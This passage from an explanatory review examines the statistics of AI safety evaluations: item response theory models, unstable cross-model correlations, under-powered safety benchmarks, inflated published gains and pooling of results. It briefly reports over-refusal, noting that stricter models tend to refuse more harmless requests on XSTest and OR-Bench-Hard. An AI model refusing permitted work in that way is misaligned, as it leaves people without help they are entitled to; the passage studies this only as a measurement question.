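However, the amount of chance disagreement depends on how the answers are scored. When the team repeated the test, the median service's results changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but 25% of TruthfulQA items. TruthfulQA's scorer measures how similar an answer is to reference answers, and small differences in wording can push an answer over the threshold. So a disagreement of 33.6% is suspicious only for a service whose repeat tests agree closely.

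### Separating reasoning from safety

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a nonprofit AI research institute, analyses reasoning and safety benchmarks together. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which the probability of success on an item can depend on several abilities. With two abilities, the usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))

The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability matters for the item, and d sets how easy the item is. If an item depends equally on both abilities, an intervention that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the probability of success unchanged.

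Ai2 fitted its model to the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. Ai2 did not give the method these labels, but it found two main abilities that matched this division. The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each ability. It omits the signs of the safety correlations because the direction of a fitted ability scale is arbitrary.

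| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Strength of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Some of these correlations, such as MMLU-Pro's, are partly circular because Ai2 estimated the abilities from the same benchmark items. The BBQ result is more informative because developers commonly use BBQ as a safety benchmark. If a model's BBQ score falls after an intervention, the model may have become either more biased or worse at following who did what in the question.

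WMDP has the opposite problem. Ai2 counts a failure to give the hazardous answer as success, so any damage to general reasoning would look like an improvement in safety. Unlearning studies therefore need a general test such as MMLU alongside WMDP, as Li and colleagues had in their study of RMU. For a benchmark like XSTest, which is split about evenly between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, the tester should report the two halves separately, because the average score doesn't change if a model starts refusing ten points more of each.

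HarmBench is strongly linked to safety, but it mixes different behaviors. Ai2 found that its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 81 models. Separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests predicted held-out answers better than any single ability did. The paper suggests that the copyright score depends mostly on which texts a model has memorized. Refusal training could make a model much safer on direct requests while barely changing its score on the copyright questions, which make up a large part of HarmBench.

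The same paper compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same overall HarmBench ability. They differed on 13 items, but on only one when the researchers matched them on each of the three abilities separately. This fits the idea that combining different behaviors in one score creates apparent differences between developers. But Stewart and colleagues warn that matching on separate scores could also hide real differences, and they had only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other.

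The number of abilities such a study finds depends on which benchmarks and models it includes. Ai2 found one main safety ability alongside reasoning, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two among safety benchmarks alone. The models in Ai2's study were all released by March 2025, so newer models may show a different pattern. Ai2's method correctly predicted 79% of results on unseen items, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's average, but the plain average ranked models slightly better.

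### What correlations across models can show

Correlations across models help testers choose benchmarks by showing which ones rank models in nearly the same order and which safety scores mostly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, so a capability gain can be mistaken for a safety advance. It also points out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a benchmark that measured nothing useful could have one too.

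These correlations say very little about what an intervention does to a particular model. Suppose three invented models receive the same safety training:

| Model | Reasoning before and after | Safety before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 47 | 60 to 70 |
| B | 60 to 57 | 70 to 80 |
| C | 70 to 67 | 80 to 90 |

Across models, reasoning and safety are perfectly positively correlated both before and after the training, yet the training made every model worse at reasoning. The correlation might exist because developers with more money can pay for both better reasoning and more safety work. A negative correlation across models would be just as uninformative about the effect of training. The negative relationship between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores shows that stricter models tend to refuse more harmless requests, but a particular training method might improve both scores.

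Correlations across a small number of models are also unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* Across seven models, the ability to recognise harmless behavior in other agents' records correlated at −0.64 with refusing to carry out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

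Even about 20 models are too few to detect most relationships. Wang and colleagues put the minimum detectable correlation at about 0.62 for a panel of that size. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 85 independent models, and many released models are not independent. For example, the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include 36 from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral.

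Researchers can adjust for some of the differences between models. *AI Cartography* separates general ability from the effects of model size and common training choices, and Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data and safety methods to adjust for those.

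## Audits of published practice: how often claims could be told from noise

Finding out how common these problems are takes audits of many papers, not re-analyses of individual ones. Some existing audits count how often papers report uncertainty, and others estimate how often tests had enough statistical power. Neither measures how often a reported side effect lies within the noise. A 40-point drop can be too large to attribute to chance even if the paper gives no error bars, and a paper that reports error bars carefully may still have tested too few items to detect a real change.

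### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences, nearly all since 2020. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When two of the 29 expert reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true figure could therefore be several points higher or lower than 16%. The 16% also covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, and safety papers may do better or worse. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the figure does not mean every reported difference is noise.

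Developers' own safety reports may be less informative still. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, which found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of tests. Readers can use these two numbers to calculate the uncertainty in a result. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But the team sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would see a harmful one.

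*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests, including the software, model settings and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks averaged 0.66. The study is a small pilot. When papers omit these details, it is hard to explain why two teams get different scores for the same model.

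### Error bars that are too small

Some published error bars leave out most of the noise. Messing lists several benchmarks whose intervals cover only repeated runs on the same items, which excludes data noise. One is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. (Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so this is only a rough check.)

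Kaplan, citing Messing, reports that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper gives 53% to 70% for its safety and political ideology tasks. Even if the range is 40% to 60%, a difference that appears to be 1.96 standard errors is really 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors.

Adding items can make a reported interval less likely to contain the target value, because the interval shrinks while the error from using one judge and one prompt stays the same. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, nominal 95% intervals from a single LLM judge contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches.

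These figures apply to single scores, mostly ones given by LLM judges, so they overstate the error in a before-and-after comparison. On MMLU, which needs no judge, prompt wording contributed less than 3% of the variance. That figure excludes one prompt that did not ask for a letter answer, which led to many cut-off answers. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

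### How often tests had enough power

The classic audit of power predates current language models. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, studied 14 papers that claimed progress on GLUE, then a standard set of language tasks. They compared the average claimed gain on each task with the minimum detectable effect for a new model tested against the best existing one:

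| Task | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from tests with at least 80% power, and that about 51% would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers had reported no significance test. Card and colleagues lacked item-level results for most comparisons, so they predicted the number of flips using results from other models. The 46% may be too high, because they based the expected size of each gain on other published gains. If those were exaggerated, the tests would look more powerful than they were.

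Kaur similarly analyzed whether eight safety test suites could detect an intervention that cuts a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). AdvBench (520 prompts) had 22.6%. A model with a 1% harm rate gives about five harmful responses on AdvBench, so halving the rate removes only two or three.

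Kaur calculates that reaching 80% power would require about 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test, or 3,679 with a one-sided test. The power figures for the eight suites match the one-sided test. With a two-sided test, SafetyBench would have only about 47% power.

These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. Giving both versions the same prompts could considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the safer version stops giving half of the harmful responses and gives no new ones. McNemar's exact test needs at least six such changes to show a significant difference. Even then, getting six changes 80% of the time would take about 1,600 prompts, three times as many as AdvBench contains.

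The result also depends on the assumed harm rate. If the rate is 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites have enough power. And the suites don't all measure harmful responses. Kaur counts XSTest's harmless prompts, and SafetyBench is multiple choice.

Detecting a difference is also harder than bounding one model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the upper 95% limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. A safety team could therefore have good evidence that a model is rarely harmful on such prompts but poor evidence that the intervention lowered its harm rate.

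### The missing census of side effects

No one seems to have published a count of how many side effects reported in safety papers exceed the noise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers the safety tax, and Ulurmak and Kurban cover the related alignment tax, but neither gives such a count. The closest available figure is the 51% from Card and colleagues, which concerns claims of progress on older tasks.

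*ReSI* (2026) reports MMLU-Pro changes between −0.90 and +2.30 points for three models after safety training, which it describes as single-run comparisons. If the team used all 12,032 questions, the rule of thumb gives a significance threshold of at most 0.9 points. The 2.30-point gain is then well outside the noise of the test, and the 0.90-point loss is borderline.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares its score changes with 95% intervals and reports that scores stay inside them in most of its tests of one kind of training. This is better than giving no intervals, but it doesn't establish that the loss is small, because the intervals can be wide. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a single score's interval extends about seven points either way.

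A census of side effects would need:

- **A fixed list of papers.** For example, it could cover every safety paper at certain conferences in one year, and every before-and-after difference in those papers, including ones the abstract leaves out.
- **Item-level results for both versions of each model.** Totals alone would leave most small changes undecided.
- **Run counts.** Auditors need to know how many times each model answered each item and how many copies the team trained.
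- **A rule fixed in advance.** It should specify the test, the equivalence margin, the correction for multiple comparisons and the kinds of noise that count. For the 40 differences in Jia and colleagues' table, the choice of noise alone moves the number of significant results from three to 20.

The auditors could then sort claims into three groups: those where the change exceeds the noise, those where the data rule out a meaningful change, and those too imprecise to show either. Estimating a share near 50% to within 10 points would take about 96 independent claims. Claims from the same paper often share a baseline and so aren't independent, which means a census of side effects would need nearly that many papers. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of whether claims from a public collection of AI tests can be replayed, proposes a follow-up that registers claims before the outcomes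 are known. The census could also register claims in advance.

The item-level work is feasible even for an independent researcher. Cacioli preregistered the study and collected 80,000 answers from four models on one graphics card. The number of runs also matters. In the study's Llama comparison, a quarter of the items that flipped in a single run at temperature zero showed no reliable change over ten runs at ordinary temperature.

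*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 4,848 combinations of question and trained model for changes in success rate and found changes in 32 after correcting for the number of tests. It rightly describes ability as preserved "within the resolution of this evaluation". With 32 attempts before training and 32 after, a 50% success rate on a question would have to change by about 35 percentage points for the change to be detected reliably, even without the correction, so many smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

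### Why published benefits tend to be too large

Suppose a safety intervention improves a model's true score by two points, and many teams each test it once on GPQA Diamond. At 59% accuracy, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so a measured gain must be at least 6.9 points to be significant. Every team that finds a significant gain therefore overstates the true gain at least threefold.

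The average exaggeration follows from the normal distribution. The threshold is (6.9 − 2)/3.5 = 1.39 standard errors above the true gain, so about 8% of teams exceed it. The average result among those teams is

2 + 3.5 × φ(1.39)/0.082 = 8.5 points

where φ is the height of the normal curve. If only significant gains reach publication, readers will see a benefit more than four times its true size. Another 0.6% of teams will find a significant loss, although the true effect is a gain. Card and colleagues call these two mistakes Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors.

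The exaggeration disappears on larger benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Assumed accuracy | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 59% | 8% | 8.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 68% | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 80% | nearly 100% | 2.0 |

Choosing among many results has a similar effect even without a significance test. Messing gives the expected inflation from reporting the best of K results as E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ, where each Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the noise in one result. For ten results, the first factor is 1.54. If an intervention does nothing and a team tests it on ten benchmarks with independent noise and a standard error of two points each, the best result will be a gain of about three points on average.

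Developers can also choose among versions of a model. Messing cites a report that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the best score became public. Messing projects that picking the best of 27 equally capable variants adds about 10 points on the site's rating scale, given the number of human votes a model typically has at launch. If one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the projected gain would be 41 points, because extra matches don't average out the judge's own error.

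*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for the leaders of 14 benchmarks. The study repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. It then scaled this excess to the full benchmark's size. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, correcting for the inflation lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

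The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous leader's score was also inflated and part of the inflation cancels in the difference between the two scores.

A team comparing several versions of a safety method can avoid most of this bias by picking the best version on half of the items and reporting its score on the other half. Xu and colleagues tested their correction with such splits. On the held-out half, the selected leaders' scores were off by 2.38 points on average without the correction and 0.73 with it.

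There is less direct evidence that researchers withhold unfavourable results. If they publish mainly significant results, small studies should report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues tested this in 117 comparisons based on human ratings and found a very weak correlation between study size and effect size in that direction (−0.07, p = 0.32).

In safety research, the filter may also favour different results in different papers. A team that wants to demonstrate a safety tax has reason to emphasise large losses, while one presenting a new method has reason to emphasise small losses for its own method and large ones for rival methods.

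### When small results can be pooled

Many small results can be informative together even if none is significant alone. The usual way to combine them is to weight each difference d by its precision, w = 1/SE²:

pooled difference = Σwd / Σw, with standard error 1/√Σw

If 24 independent studies each measured the two-point benefit above with a standard error of 3.5, the pooled standard error would be 0.7. The pooled test would then have 80% power, compared with less than 10% for one study.

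In *ReSI*, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 1.31 to 2.07 points on all four models. At 85% accuracy on 541 prompts, a drop on one model has to exceed about three points to be distinguished from noise, so each drop alone could be noise. If nothing had changed, four independent results would all move in the same direction one time in eight. Their average drop, roughly 1.7 points, would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero. The paper describes the scores as close to the originals, but together the drops suggest that the intervention slightly reduced instruction following.

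The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because all four models were tested on the same prompts. If k results have equal standard errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single result. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten results is only as precise as the average of about 2.7 independent ones. Results that share a baseline, a set of items or a model family should not count as separate evidence without an adjustment.

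Pooling also requires including every result, significant or not. Ten significant gains from the GPQA example would average 8.5 points, with an apparent interval of about 6.3 to 10.6, which excludes the true gain of two points. Adding more studies selected in the same way would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The pooled studies must also measure similar effects. Five passes of training on refusals and a single pass on mixed data may have different true effects, and a pooled average might describe neither. A random-effects model allows for this by estimating how much the true effects vary between studies, but that estimate is unreliable with only a few studies.

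### What reporting tools make easy

The LM Evaluation Harness, widely used open-source software for running benchmarks, can save a model's result on every item. Kübler and colleagues built their paired tests on it. The evalci library, which Chandrahas describes, reads the harness's saved results. One command takes a table with one row per item and model and computes the difference between two models, its 95% interval and a paired p-value. Other commands correct for multiple comparisons, resample clustered items or estimate how many items a test needs. The library's main functions don't include an equivalence test, but users can check whether the interval lies above a margin they fixed beforehand.

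Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a similar tool, evalstats, for tests with fewer than 100 items. It chooses a statistical method to suit the data and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals on small tests because they were often badly calibrated in simulations. Since evalci reports bootstrap intervals with its comparisons, evalstats is probably the safer choice for a 30-problem exam like AIME.

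Arawjo's tool also corrects for the bias of LLM judges, using a sample of human-scored answers. In its simplest form, the corrected average is the judge's average over all the answers plus the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the sample. If the judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 4.0, and people score 50 of them 0.3 points lower on average than the judge, the corrected average is 3.7. The sample should include answers from both versions of the model, in case the judge's bias differs between them.

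This correction is still needed when the judge and humans agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false positive for many numeric measures was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that a small, consistent bias barely lowers agreement, and a precise judge adds little noise to mask it.

None of these tools can recover item-level results that the team didn't save, or correct for benchmarks that the team tried but left out of the paper.
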